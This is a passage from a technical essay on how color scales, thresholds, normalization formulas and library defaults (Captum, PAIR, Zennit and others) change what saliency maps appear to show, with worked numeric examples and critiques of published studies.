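Changing the color scale affects every pixel. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested three scales with 455 people. Two, BWR and Coolwarm, run from blue through a pale midpoint to red. The third, Cividis, runs from dark blue to yellow and is designed to be readable for people with color vision deficiency. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three attribution methods and decided whether the model's prediction was correct.

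Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, although the participants' average confidence was 73%. Labarta and colleagues report no difference in accuracy between the color scales. This is weak evidence that color doesn't matter, because if people can't extract the answer from a heatmap in any color, the experiment can't show that one color makes it easier. The statistical tests also compare participants with and without visual impairments within each scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other.

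Color may have affected how the task felt. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly color blindness, were less confident and found the task harder. Cividis didn't remove this gap. For perceived efficiency, the gap had an effect size of 0.25 for BWR, 0.52 for Cividis and 0.69 for Coolwarm. The reported p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are too large for effects of that size in groups of 377 and 78 people, so those two results probably come from fewer participants, and the differences between color maps need caution.

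The background can influence which end of a color scale viewers take to mean "more". *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) studied scales that run steadily from dark to light. When a scale looked like a single color at varying opacity, viewers tended to take colors that contrasted more with the background to mean larger quantities. The lightness of the background had no effect for the other scales.

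The experiments used general data visualizations, but the finding may also apply to saliency maps. On a white page, a black-to-white map can look like black ink of varying strength, so a reader might take the darkest areas to be the most important, although they are the least important in the usual gray saliency map. A labeled color bar would prevent this mistake. It is harder to predict how readers will interpret overlays, because the contrast varies between the light and dark areas of the photograph.

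### A threshold chosen by its score

When a program evaluates a map, the experimenter can try several cut-offs and keep the one with the highest score. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing attribution methods on brain scans from about 45,000 people. The researchers trained networks to predict measurements tied to a known part of the brain, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after statistically removing influences shared with other regions. Erasing that part from the scans made the networks' predictions almost worthless, which is good evidence that the region can serve as a ground-truth mask.

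They processed each brain map in four steps:

1. Take absolute values.
2. Blur the map slightly, with a Gaussian filter 4 mm wide at half its height.
3. Divide by the value at the 99th percentile.
4. Set everything below a chosen percentile to zero.

For the last step, Siegel and colleagues tried the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles on brain images and, in a parallel experiment, the 0th, 70th, 80th, 90th and 95th on ImageNet photographs. They chose the 99th for brain images and the 95th for photographs because these gave the highest scores in nearly all cases.

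Their main score is mass accuracy, the share of a map's total that falls inside the mask. Like squaring, a threshold can raise this score a great deal without improving the attribution. Suppose the object in the long-tailed map covers 100 pixels: the 20 strongest, 40 of the 80 with a value of 6, and 40 of those with a value of 2.5.

| Processing | Mass accuracy | Object pixels above zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
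| None | 0.61 | 100 |
| Clip at 30 | 0.55 | 100 |
| Clip at 6 | 0.37 | 100 |
| Set values below 6 to zero | 0.82 | 60 |
| Set values below 30 to zero | 1.00 | 20 |

The last map gets a perfect score even though it shows only a fifth of the object, because mass accuracy doesn't penalize missed parts. Clipping lowers the score here because it removes value from the strongest pixels, which all lie on the object. The same clipping would make the rest of the object easier to see.

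The high scores at the 99th percentile show that the strongest values were mostly in the right place, but not that this threshold gives readers the most informative picture or that the values it removed were irrelevant to the model's output. In both experiments the chosen threshold was the highest one tried, so a higher one might have scored better. Siegel and colleagues excluded thresholds above the 99th percentile for brain images because the maps became too sparse to interpret, so the final choice depended partly on visual judgement as well as on the score.

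Choosing a threshold this way could also favor one method over another. Siegel and colleagues checked for this by giving every method its own best threshold for each task. The scores hardly changed and the ranking stayed the same, with SmoothGrad ahead of Grad-CAM and LRP on brain scans. SmoothGrad is therefore unlikely to have come out ahead only because the others had an unsuitable threshold. But the 99th percentile was already the best choice in nearly every case, so the check changed few thresholds. It provides little evidence about how the methods would rank without a threshold.

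Another of their measures, which gives firmer support, scores each brain region by the 99th percentile of the values inside it and counts how often the correct region is among the top three. SmoothGrad succeeded in at least 99% of cases on each of eight tasks, while standard Grad-CAM ranged from 0% to 84%. A threshold applied to the whole map can't change the order of regions whose scores remain above it, so SmoothGrad's advantage here is unlikely to come from the cut-off.

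The comparison between brain scans and photographs is less reliable. On photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did relatively poorly, the reverse of the brain-scan results. Siegel and colleagues attribute this reversal to differences between the two kinds of image, but they also processed the maps differently. They took absolute values of the brain maps, but for photographs they summed the color channels and then discarded negative totals. SmoothGrad averages raw gradients, which can be negative on a dark object, so discarding negative totals may have erased correctly located parts of its maps. Repeating the photograph analysis with absolute values would show how much of the reversal comes from the images.

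## What does normalizing a map do to zero, sign and scale?

Siegel and colleagues normalized each brain map by dividing it by its own 99th percentile. Normalization preserves the order of the pixels, but some formulas change which score ends up at zero, and nearly all remove the overall size of the scores.

### The formulas on four pixels

The table uses a signed map of four pixels with scores of −8, −2, 0 and 2. The first pixel has the most influence on the model's output and the third has none.

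| Normalization | Formula for each score m | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max | (m − min) / (max − min) | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| Max | m / max | −4, −1, 0, 1 |
| Max-abs | m / largest absolute value | −1, −0.25, 0, 0.25 |
| L1 | m / sum of absolute values | −0.67, −0.17, 0, 0.17 |
| L2 | m / square root of the sum of squares | −0.94, −0.24, 0, 0.24 |
| Z-score | (m − mean) / standard deviation | −1.60, 0, 0.53, 1.07 |
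| Absolute values, then max-abs | \|m\| / largest absolute value | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 |

On a gray scale, min-max normalization makes the strongest pixel black and gives the pixel with no influence a brightness of 204 out of 255. Max-abs normalization keeps zero at zero, but the result needs a diverging color scale. Taking absolute values first makes the strongest pixel the brightest.

Formulas that only divide keep zero at zero. Min-max and z-score normalization also subtract a value, so they move zero. Min-max puts it at −min / (max − min), here 8/10. The z-score subtracts the mean, here −2, so the pixel with a score of −2 becomes 0 and the pixel with no influence becomes 0.53. Each formula would give the same output for this map as for one with scores of 0, 6, 8 and 10, which has no negative scores.

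If a min-max map of the scores −8, −2, 0 and 2 is shown with a diverging color scale, the neutral color falls at 0.5, which corresponds to a score of −3 rather than 0. A caption that gives the range as −1 to 1 doesn't show which normalization was used. Max-abs normalization turns these scores into −1, −0.25, 0 and 0.25, while stretching the min-max result to the same range produces −1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) normalizes its maps to the range −1 to 1 and warns in a footnote that doing so may ignore peculiarities of some attribution methods.

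Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, normalize by the second moment, the average of the squared scores. If all the maps have the same number of pixels, dividing by its square root is the same as L2 normalization except for a constant factor. Zero stays at zero, and a single extreme pixel affects the scale less than with max-abs normalization, where that pixel alone sets the scale.

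Min-max normalization is mostly harmless after taking absolute values, because an image usually has some pixels with scores near zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two families of image classifier, processes every map in this order. But in a short sentence, every token may matter. If three tokens have L2 norms of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, min-max normalization turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the last token seems to have no influence.

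*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), another benchmark, keeps only positive scores before normalizing each map. The four pixels become 0, 0, 0 and 1, with the strongest pixel set to 0 because its score is negative. The benchmark drops negative scores because some of the methods it compares produce none, and it normalizes because some of its metrics use fixed thresholds or noise levels.

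### One scale per map or one for the whole set

When each map gets its own scale, its brightness doesn't indicate the overall size of its gradients. A shared scale instead divides every map in a set by the same number, such as the largest absolute value in the set, so a map whose scores are a hundredth the size of another's would look black.

Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured input gradients on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images altered to fool them. The table gives the average L1 norm of the gradient.

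| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 71 |

Gradient norms also differed between images for the same network. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average was 75.9 on images where an attack succeeded and 11.0 where it failed. If each image's map were scaled separately, the brightness would not show this difference.

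These are gradients of the loss, the error that training minimizes, rather than of a class score. Loss gradients shrink when a network is confident in the correct answer, so the ratios might differ for class scores.

On a shared scale, the weaker maps would be almost black. Scaling each map to full brightness lets a reader see that the adversarially trained networks' gradients follow the edges in the photograph, while the ordinary networks' gradients look like noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already shown the same difference after clipping gradients to within three standard deviations of their mean and rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1.

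Separate scales are therefore suited to showing where a model is sensitive, and a shared scale to showing how sensitive it is. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show both by scaling each map separately and printing its norm beside it.

### Subtracting two normalized maps

Scaling each map separately causes more trouble when someone then does arithmetic with the maps. Smilkov and colleagues wanted to know whether the maps for two classes in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog, differ. They scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and showed the difference on a color scale from blue through gray to red.

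Here are four invented pixels, with absolute gradients for the two classes:

| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Cat minus dog | Cat, scaled | Dog, scaled | Scaled difference | Color |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 8 | 2 | +6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Gray |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | Blue |
| R | 3 | 2 | +1 | 0.38 | 1 | −0.62 | Blue |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gray |

Scaling removes the large difference at P and creates one at Q, where the two gradients have the same size. At R, it reverses the direction of the difference, so a pixel with a larger gradient for "cat" gets the color for "dog".

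With signed gradients, a pixel that affects neither score can appear colored. Suppose the cat gradients run from −8 to 2 and the dog gradients from −2 to 8. Scaling each map to [0, 1] turns a gradient of zero into 0.8 in the cat map and 0.2 in the dog map, and the difference of +0.6 is clearly red. Smilkov and colleagues' caption describes scaling the gradients but doesn't mention absolute values, so the figure could have been made with either signed or absolute gradients.

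If one class has much larger gradients everywhere, the unscaled difference mostly repeats that class's map. Scaling the maps first shows how each class's sensitivity is distributed over the image relative to the other's. Because this compares relative brightness, the cat score isn't necessarily more sensitive where the difference is red.

Smilkov and colleagues used the figure to compare attribution methods and judged that SmoothGrad separated the classes best. Scaling could have contributed. A few extreme values push the rest of a scaled map toward one level, so the difference between two such maps is mostly gray. SmoothGrad averages many gradients, which should reduce the extremes and leave more color. Capping the outliers before scaling, as they recommend elsewhere in the paper, would reduce this advantage.

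Subtracting the signed gradients before any scaling avoids the problem, because

∂(cat score)/∂x − ∂(dog score)/∂x = ∂(cat score − dog score)/∂x

The result is also an input gradient, showing how each input value affects the cat score minus the dog score. Max-abs normalization can then fit it to a diverging color scale without moving zero.

### Averaging maps from different methods

When maps from several attribution methods are averaged, the normalization formula determines how much each method counts. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* combined seven methods for a ResNet18 classifier in 2022, and PolyCAM dominated when the maps were not normalized. PolyCAM multiplies activations inside the network and can produce any positive number, whereas RISE scores lie between 0 and 1 and SmoothGrad scores are usually small values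 around zero.

The normalization formula also matters. For example, one method might give four pixels scores of 0.001, 0, 0 and 0.008, while another gives them 10, 9, 8 and 0.

| Normalization before averaging | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rank of pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4th |
| Min-max | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2nd |
| Z-score | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0.01 | 2nd |
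| L2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1st |
| L1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 1st |

Normalization can change the ranking of pixels in an average of maps only through its divisors. Min-max and z-score normalization also subtract a value from each map, but they subtract it equally from every pixel, so the subtraction can't change the order. Min-max gives every map the same range, so a broad map with many high scores contributes a larger total than a map with one sharp peak. L1 normalization gives every map the same total of absolute values, which favors the peak. In the study's tests on real maps, broad methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE contributed more after min-max normalization.

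It then tested the averages on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the insertion and deletion tests that Huang and Liu also used. Min-max normalization did best on insertion, and L1 and L2 did best on deletion. The z-score was close to the best on both, so the study recommends it as a compromise.

The deletion result is weaker evidence than the insertion result. In the study's main comparison, ten ways of combining z-scored maps had ImageNet deletion scores between 0.0295 and 0.0324, and according to the study, the smallest of these differences are too small to choose between methods.

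### Normalization and human gaze

Normalization can also determine whether an experiment finds an effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) used attribution scores to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. In a well-known 1999 experiment, people looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys. When they heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone mentioned it. "The boy will move" didn't single out an object in this way.

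Shankar and colleagues used the same 18 pictures with four versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Their attribution method extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs and gives each combination of a token and an image patch a signed score. They added up the scores around each object and calculated

target preference = score of the target − average score of the other objects

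They looked for a higher target preference after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move", before the sentence names the object. They either left the scores unchanged, set negative scores to zero, shifted all objects' scores so that the lowest became zero, or applied softmax. Softmax replaces each score a by exp(a) and divides by the sum of these values over all objects. The table gives the estimated effect, with its p-value in brackets.

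| CLIP version | None | Negative scores set to 0 | Shift | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.226 (0.354) | 0.262 (0.011) | 0.210 (0.006) | 0.001 (0.187) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | −0.834 (0.363) | 0.227 (0.007) | 0.098 (0.103) | 0.001 (0.111) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | −0.152 (0.877) | 0.263 (0.010) | 0.220 (<0.001) | 0.001 (0.035) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, quickgelu | −4.42 (0.199) | 0.318 (0.002) | 0.256 (<0.001) | 0.002 (0.005) |

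Without normalization, no model showed a statistically significant effect, and three of the four estimates had the wrong sign. The expected effect appeared in all four models after discarding negative scores, in three after shifting and in two after softmax. Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task.

Much of the improvement may instead come from rescaling. Shifting all objects' scores by the same amount can't change the target preference. If the target has a score of 5 and the others average 3, the difference is 2, and it is still 2 after subtracting 1 from every score. By the published formula, the "Shift" column should therefore match the "None" column, but it doesn't, so some further rescaling must have taken place. According to the main text, the version without negative scores also scales each total to 1. This step is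 missing from the formula in the appendix, and the shifted version may have included it too.

If so, putting every picture on a similar scale probably accounts for most of the difference. Without this step, a few pictures with very large scores can dominate the others, which would explain how an estimate of −4.42 could be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Discarding negative scores added only one model to the three that already showed the effect, and in that model the shifted scores gave a result in the same direction.

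The softmax estimates are tiny for a separate reason. Unlike the other formulas, softmax depends on the size of the raw scores, so small scores produce almost equal outputs. If two objects have scores of 0.02 and 0, softmax gives 0.505 and 0.495, whereas scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88 and 0.12.

The evidence for any one treatment is limited because all four comparisons use the same 18 pictures. Shankar and colleagues also excluded a fifth version of CLIP, in which the target object already had a negative score at the verb, so the four-out-of-four result omits a model for which negative scores were clearly a problem.

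### Tests with known object locations

Research on object localization includes larger tests with known answers. A classifier trained only on image labels produces a class activation map (CAM), a coarse map that is the sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, each weighted by its importance for the class. A program then draws a box around the pixels above a threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains that researchers normalize each map because the highest and lowest scores differ vastly between images.

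In that survey, some methods used max normalization and others used min-max, in some cases with the same threshold of 0.2. On the four-pixel map, this threshold keeps one pixel after max normalization and three after min-max normalization, including the pixel with no influence. Normalization matters here because one threshold applies to all images.

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) compared four normalization formulas on six localization methods, three networks and three datasets. The formulas were min-max, max and two variants of min-max. One variant replaces the maximum with the 90th percentile. The other, which the paper proposed, replaces the minimum with a percentile chosen on separate images with known object locations. Every combination was tested at its best threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain the differences.

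The table shows average scores over the three networks for the original CAM method and for Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the training images. CUB is a dataset of bird photographs. A higher score means the result matches the object's true location better.

| Method and dataset | Min-max | Max | 90th percentile as maximum | Low percentile as minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAM, ImageNet | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
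| CAM, CUB | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| CAM, OpenImages | 60.0 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| Hide-and-Seek, CUB | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |

Min-max normalization failed on images with a small area of unusually low scores. In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, zero becomes 0.2. If one spot drops to −0.4, zero becomes 0.5, the whole background brightens, and the bounding box may grow to cover the entire image. On CUB, with Hide-and-Seek and the VGG16 network, min-max normalization led to a wrong box for almost every image whose lowest score was below −0.07.

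Negative scores seem to be the main cause. When Kim and colleagues set the classifier's negative weights to zero, which removes many of the low scores, max normalization lost its advantage. Hide-and-Seek then scored 75.3 on CUB with min-max and 74.9 with max. The percentile minimum still scored highest, at 77.3, but choosing its cut-off required images with known object locations, which the simpler formulas don't need.

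A very low minimum has the same effect on a signed gradient map. If the map's scores run from −10 to 10, min-max normalization maps zero to 0.5, which is medium gray. A single pixel of −40 would raise zero to 0.8 and make all the unimportant pixels bright. Taking absolute values first prevents this, much as removing negative weights did for CAMs.

The sizes of the gains probably don't carry over to gradient maps. Kim and colleagues left out gradient-based methods, which they considered too heavy for practical use. CAMs are smooth, whereas gradient maps have isolated extremes of both signs. In the ratios Kim and colleagues report, the maxima of CAMs varied at least eight times as much as their minima. Capping high values at a percentile lowered the CAM scores on CUB and OpenImages, but it can make a gradient map readable when it would otherwise be nearly black.

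Max normalization is also riskier for gradients. It leaves negative scores below any positive threshold, which does little harm when they mark areas that count against the class. But in a raw gradient map, negative scores could mark the dark ball, and the box would then miss the ball.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) tested gradients as object locators but did not compare normalization formulas. On OpenImages, the plain gradient scored 54.8, integrated gradients 57.5 and CAM 60.5, while a blob in the center of every image scored 46.7. The researchers first blurred the gradient maps heavily because such maps are "noisy and peaky". Blurring spreads out the isolated extremes that would otherwise set the scale, so even a comparison of formulas on these blurred maps would be weak evidence of how the formulas affect raw ones.

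## Which choices do software and papers make without saying so?

The drawing functions in saliency software libraries have defaults, so users can skip the decisions described so far. A caption such as "integrated gradients" then identifies the attribution method, but not how the library merged the channels, handled the sign or set the brightness. These defaults differ enough between libraries to change which pixels a reader can see.

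### Defaults for images

The table lists the defaults of six drawing functions as of October 2026. Captum is Meta's library for PyTorch models. PAIR's *Saliency Library* comes from Google's People + AI Research group and includes SmoothGrad. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* is the drawing guide for version 1.0.0 of Zennit, a library built mainly for LRP. histox analyzes microscope slides of tissue, and signxai is another attribution library.

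| Function | Sign | Channels | Clipping | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captum, images | Absolute value, after merging | Signed sum | Strongest pixels, by share of the total (2%) | Divides by the cut-off |
| PAIR, grayscale | Absolute value, before merging | Sum | Percentile of the pixels | 0 to 1 |
| PAIR, diverging | Kept | Signed sum | Percentile of the pixels | −1 to 1, zero stays at zero |
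| Zennit | Kept | Left to the user | None | Min-max |
| histox, grayscale | Absolute value, before merging | Sum | 99th percentile | Grayscale |
| signxai | Kept | Not part of this function | 99th percentile of absolute values | Divides by the cut-off |

### Captum and PAIR on the same gradients

Captum and PAIR differ both in when they take absolute values and in what their cut-offs count. Given signed scores, Captum goes through four steps:

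1. It adds up the three channels, so opposite signs cancel.
2. It takes the absolute value of each sum.
3. It adds up the pixels from weakest to strongest until they reach 98% of the total. The last value added becomes the cut-off.
4. It divides every pixel by the cut-off and sets anything above 1 to 1.

The setting that controls step 3 is called "outlier_perc" and defaults to 2, so it is easy to mistake for the 98th percentile. PAIR's grayscale function takes the absolute value of each channel, merges the channels, and caps the result at a percentile of the pixels.

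The next table applies both procedures to an invented image of 1,000 pixels, using the 99th percentile as PAIR's cut-off. The last two columns combine one procedure's merging with the other's cut-off, to show the effect of each step separately.

| Pixels | Channel gradients | Captum | PAIR | Captum's merging, PAIR's cut-off | PAIR's merging, Captum's cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
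| 4 | (50, 30, 20) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | (10, 10, 10) | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80 | (10, −10, 0) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 900 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Captum's map shows four strong pixels and 16 faint ones, while PAIR's shows 100 pixels, 20 of them at full strength. The 80 extra pixels are missing from Captum's map because their channels cancel. The 16 pixels that are faint in Captum's map are at full strength in PAIR's because of the cut-off.

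Because of step 3, Captum clips nothing when the strongest pixel holds more than 2% of the total. The running sum can't reach 98% without that pixel, so the pixel's value becomes the cut-off. This happens in the table above. It would also happen with the long-tailed map from the earlier clipping example, where each of the four strongest pixels holds 5% of the total. Captum would leave 980 of that map's 1,000 pixels almost blank. To get the same cut-off as the 99th percentile, a user would have to raise the setting from 2 to at least 20.

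Captum's default therefore has the least effect on maps dominated by a few extreme pixels, which most need clipping. Its effect is larger but still mild on large images, where single pixels hold smaller shares of the total. The strongest 500 pixels of the fireboat map hold 7.7% of its total, so Captum would cap at most about 130 pixels. Clipping at the 99th percentile caps about 500 pixels in any 224 by 224 image. Captum's milder rule has the advantage of preserving more of the differences among the strongest pixels.

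Software also differs in whether dark or bright pixels mark the strongest saliency. Captum draws those pixels dark blue on a pale background, whereas a grayscale picture of PAIR's output normally shows them white on black.

Captum doesn't return the cut-off with the figure, and its color bar, which is off by default, shows the scores after they have been divided by the cut-off. A reader therefore can't recover the size of the original scores. If the cut-off is below 0.00001, the code warns that the result may be misleading, but it still stretches the map to full contrast. The warning goes to the person running the program and doesn't appear in the figure.

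By default, Captum plots each channel of a time series in its own panel, so attributions from different channels can't cancel, and it applies one cut-off to all the panels. A user who switches from images to heart recordings therefore gets a different aggregation rule without changing any settings.

### Signs removed before drawing starts

The comparison with PAIR assumed that the drawing function receives signed scores. Captum's saliency method takes absolute values by default, so it turns a pixel with gradients (10, −10, 0) into (10, 10, 0). The drawing function then adds these to get 20, as PAIR would. Integrated gradients keep their signs, so the drawing function adds scores of (10, −10, 0) to get 0.

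A figure that compares the two methods in Captum can therefore merge the channels by different rules even when the drawing settings are identical. A reader would naturally attribute the missing pixels to integrated gradients. If the user asks for both signs, which Captum draws in red and green, a map from the saliency method would also be entirely green, misleadingly suggesting that nothing in the image lowered the score.

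tf_keras_vis, a library for Keras models, also takes absolute gradients by default when it computes a saliency map. Choosing a signed display afterwards can't bring the signs back.

PAIR's library can remove the sign during smoothing. Its smoothing function uses 25 noisy copies of the image and has a setting called "magnitude", which is on by default. This setting is presumably the squaring that Hooker and colleagues found in the method's open-source code. If so, the output has no negative values, and the diverging display that PAIR recommends when the sign matters would show only one color. The library's example of integrated gradients with SmoothGrad leaves the setting on, so if it does square the values, someone who copies the example and writes "SmoothGrad" in the caption would be showing SmoothGrad-Squared.

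A second example in the same documentation is meant to combine SmoothGrad with Guided Backpropagation, but the code calls the function without smoothing. It still stores the result under a name that includes both methods.

### Where the neutral color falls

Zennit keeps the sign but by default uses min-max normalization with a blue-white-red color scale. White therefore needn't mark zero. The guide illustrates this with a pattern whose values run from −0.5 to 1:

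| Value | Position with min-max | Color | Position with zero fixed at the center | Color |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0 | Full blue | 0.25 | Pale blue |
| 0 | 0.33 | Pale blue | 0.5 | White |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | White | 0.63 | Pale red |
| 1 | 1 | Full red | 1 | Full red |

With the default, positive values between 0 and 0.25 appear in the color for negative ones. The map can therefore look predominantly negative, according to the guide. The version with a fixed center is "usually the best choice" for signed scores, according to the same guide, but the user has to switch it on. Taking absolute values doesn't help unless the user also changes the color scale, because the weakest pixels would otherwise appear in full blue. Another explanation library, dianna, also defaults to a blue-white-red scale with no fixed range.

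signxai avoids the problem by clipping symmetrically. It finds the 99th percentile of the absolute values, limits the scores to between minus and plus that number, and divides by it. PAIR's diverging function also leaves zero unchanged, but its documentation describes the cut-off only as a percentile "of the distribution". That could mean the signed values or their sizes. In a map with 20 pixels at −50, 20 at +10 and 960 at zero, the 99th percentile is 10 for signed values and 50 for absolute ones. With a cut-off of 10, both groups get full color. With 50, the positive group gets a fifth of it.

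Zennit leaves merging the channels to the user. Its guide describes the common practice as taking "the (absolute) sum", which could mean taking absolute values before or after summing, though the accompanying code takes them before. The guide also describes a palette setting that makes colors reach full strength closer to the center, and recommends a value of 2 for print. This setting acts much like clipping, but an author might reasonably consider it a color choice and leave it out of the methods section.

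### Colored text

For text, Captum's drawing function expects one score per token, so the user must already have reduced the embedding dimensions to one number. The function doesn't normalize the scores either. It limits them to the range from −1 to 1 and then sets the lightness of each word's background, where 100% is white:

| Score | Background | Lightness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +7 | Green | 50% |
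| +1 | Green | 50% |
| +0.4 | Green | 80% |
| +0.01 | White | 100% |
| −0.01 | White | 100% |
| −0.5 | Red | 80% |
| −1 | Red | 60% |

Raw gradient norms can easily fall outside the useful part of this range. Tokens with norms of 3, 8 and 40 would all be full green, and tokens with norms below 0.02 would all be white. In either case, the tokens would look equally important.

Positive scores (green) also get a stronger color than negative scores (red) of the same size, so a token at −0.5 has the same lightness as one at +0.4. The code contains no explanation for this, but it may be meant to compensate for green, which tends to look brighter than red at the same nominal lightness.

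Because users normalize the scores themselves, the formula can make long texts look paler than short ones. Suppose every token is equally important and the user divides the scores by their L2 norm. With four tokens, each gets a score of 0.5 and a lightness of 75%. With 100 tokens, each gets a score of 0.1 and a lightness of 95%, which is hard to distinguish from white. Max-abs normalization would give every token full color in both texts.

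### How a default spreads

The 2019 paper *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* applied the processing from the SmoothGrad code to all the methods it compared, for fairness. The main text mentions this in a sentence, but only an appendix lists the steps, and a footnote links to the file in PAIR's library.

The same procedure can affect different methods' maps differently. The paper's proposed method sets at least 75% of pixels to exactly zero in its examples. These zeros lower the cut-off, as an empty background does, so at least 4% of the nonzero pixels reach full brightness, compared with about 1% in a plain gradient map with hardly any zeros. If more than 99% of a map is zero, the cut-off is also zero, and the map can't be divided by it.

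One comparison in the paper avoids this difference by setting the weakest values in the plain gradient map to zero until it has as many zeros as the new method's map. The new method's map still looks less noisy. This is better evidence for the method than the main figure, although it relies on judgment by eye.

Absolute values also hide which quantity the paper differentiated. It used the loss, whose gradient is the negative of the gradient of the correct class's log probability, so both give the same picture once the signs are removed. To compare its two new methods numerically on 1,000 photographs, the paper scaled the maps to the same L2 norm instead of using the percentile procedure it used for its figures.

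The procedure has also spread through software. histox's *Saliency Maps* describes its attribution methods as following PAIR's implementation, and histox's grayscale function sums absolute values and clips at the 99th percentile by default. Smilkov and colleagues chose both settings by looking at maps of ordinary photographs. In stained tissue, cell nuclei are usually darker than their surroundings, so the gradient's sign might have a consistent meaning, as it does for handwritten digits. The default would discard that sign.

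### Shared protocols and different starting points

Research papers can also leave choices implicit when they do describe their processing. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods and, as mentioned earlier, takes absolute values of every map before min-max normalization. Some common step is necessary, because the methods' formulas already treat the sign differently:

| Method | Sign in the method's formula | Effect of taking absolute values later |
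| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | Absolute value | None |
| VarGrad | Variance, never negative | None |
| Grad-CAM | Negative totals set to 0 | None |
| Integrated gradients | Kept | Negative scores become positive |
| SmoothGrad | Kept | Negative scores become positive |

Suppose a region counts against the class, and integrated gradients and Grad-CAM both initially score it −8. Taking the absolute value turns the integrated-gradients score into 8, so the region looks important. Grad-CAM's ReLU has already replaced the −8 with 0, so the region looks irrelevant in that map, even though both maps go through the same protocol.

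With LRP, even the method's name doesn't settle what happens to the sign. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes gradients and LRP in a common mathematical framework, gives the formula for a widely used version with two parameters, α and β. At each neuron, α weights the positive contributions and β the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Suppose a neuron passes back a score of 1 to three inputs that contributed +6, +2 and −4:

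| Contribution | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 | Absolute value of the latter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +6 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| +2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both settings of α and β distribute a total of 1 across the inputs. The negative input ranks last under the first setting. It also ranks last under the second if its sign is kept, but taking absolute values moves it to second place. If a paper reports "LRP, absolute values" without giving α and β, readers can't tell which of the two rankings applies.

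*Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes conflicting findings partly to settings that vary between studies, such as the thresholds used for masking. The rules for processing maps are another such setting. The examples here show that a description can leave these rules unspecified, but they are too few to show how common the problem is. The benchmark's configuration files and results for each image are planned for release, which could settle details that are ambiguous in the text. For a Captum figure, such a file would need to record the library version, whether the attribution method had already taken absolute values, and the sign and outlier settings of the drawing function.

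## Can processing hide whether a map depends on the model?

If post-processing can change which pixels look important, it might also make maps from two very different networks look the same. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this in their 2019 paper on visualization. The warning arose from a 2018 dispute over a test that compares a trained network with a randomized one.

### The randomization test

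A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this in 2018 by replacing trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working toward the input until no trained weights remained. After each step, the test produced a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

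The main experiment randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps. It used three measures of similarity:

- Rank correlation, both with and without absolute values.
- Structural similarity (SSIM), on signed maps only.
- The correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a picture. This also used signed maps only.

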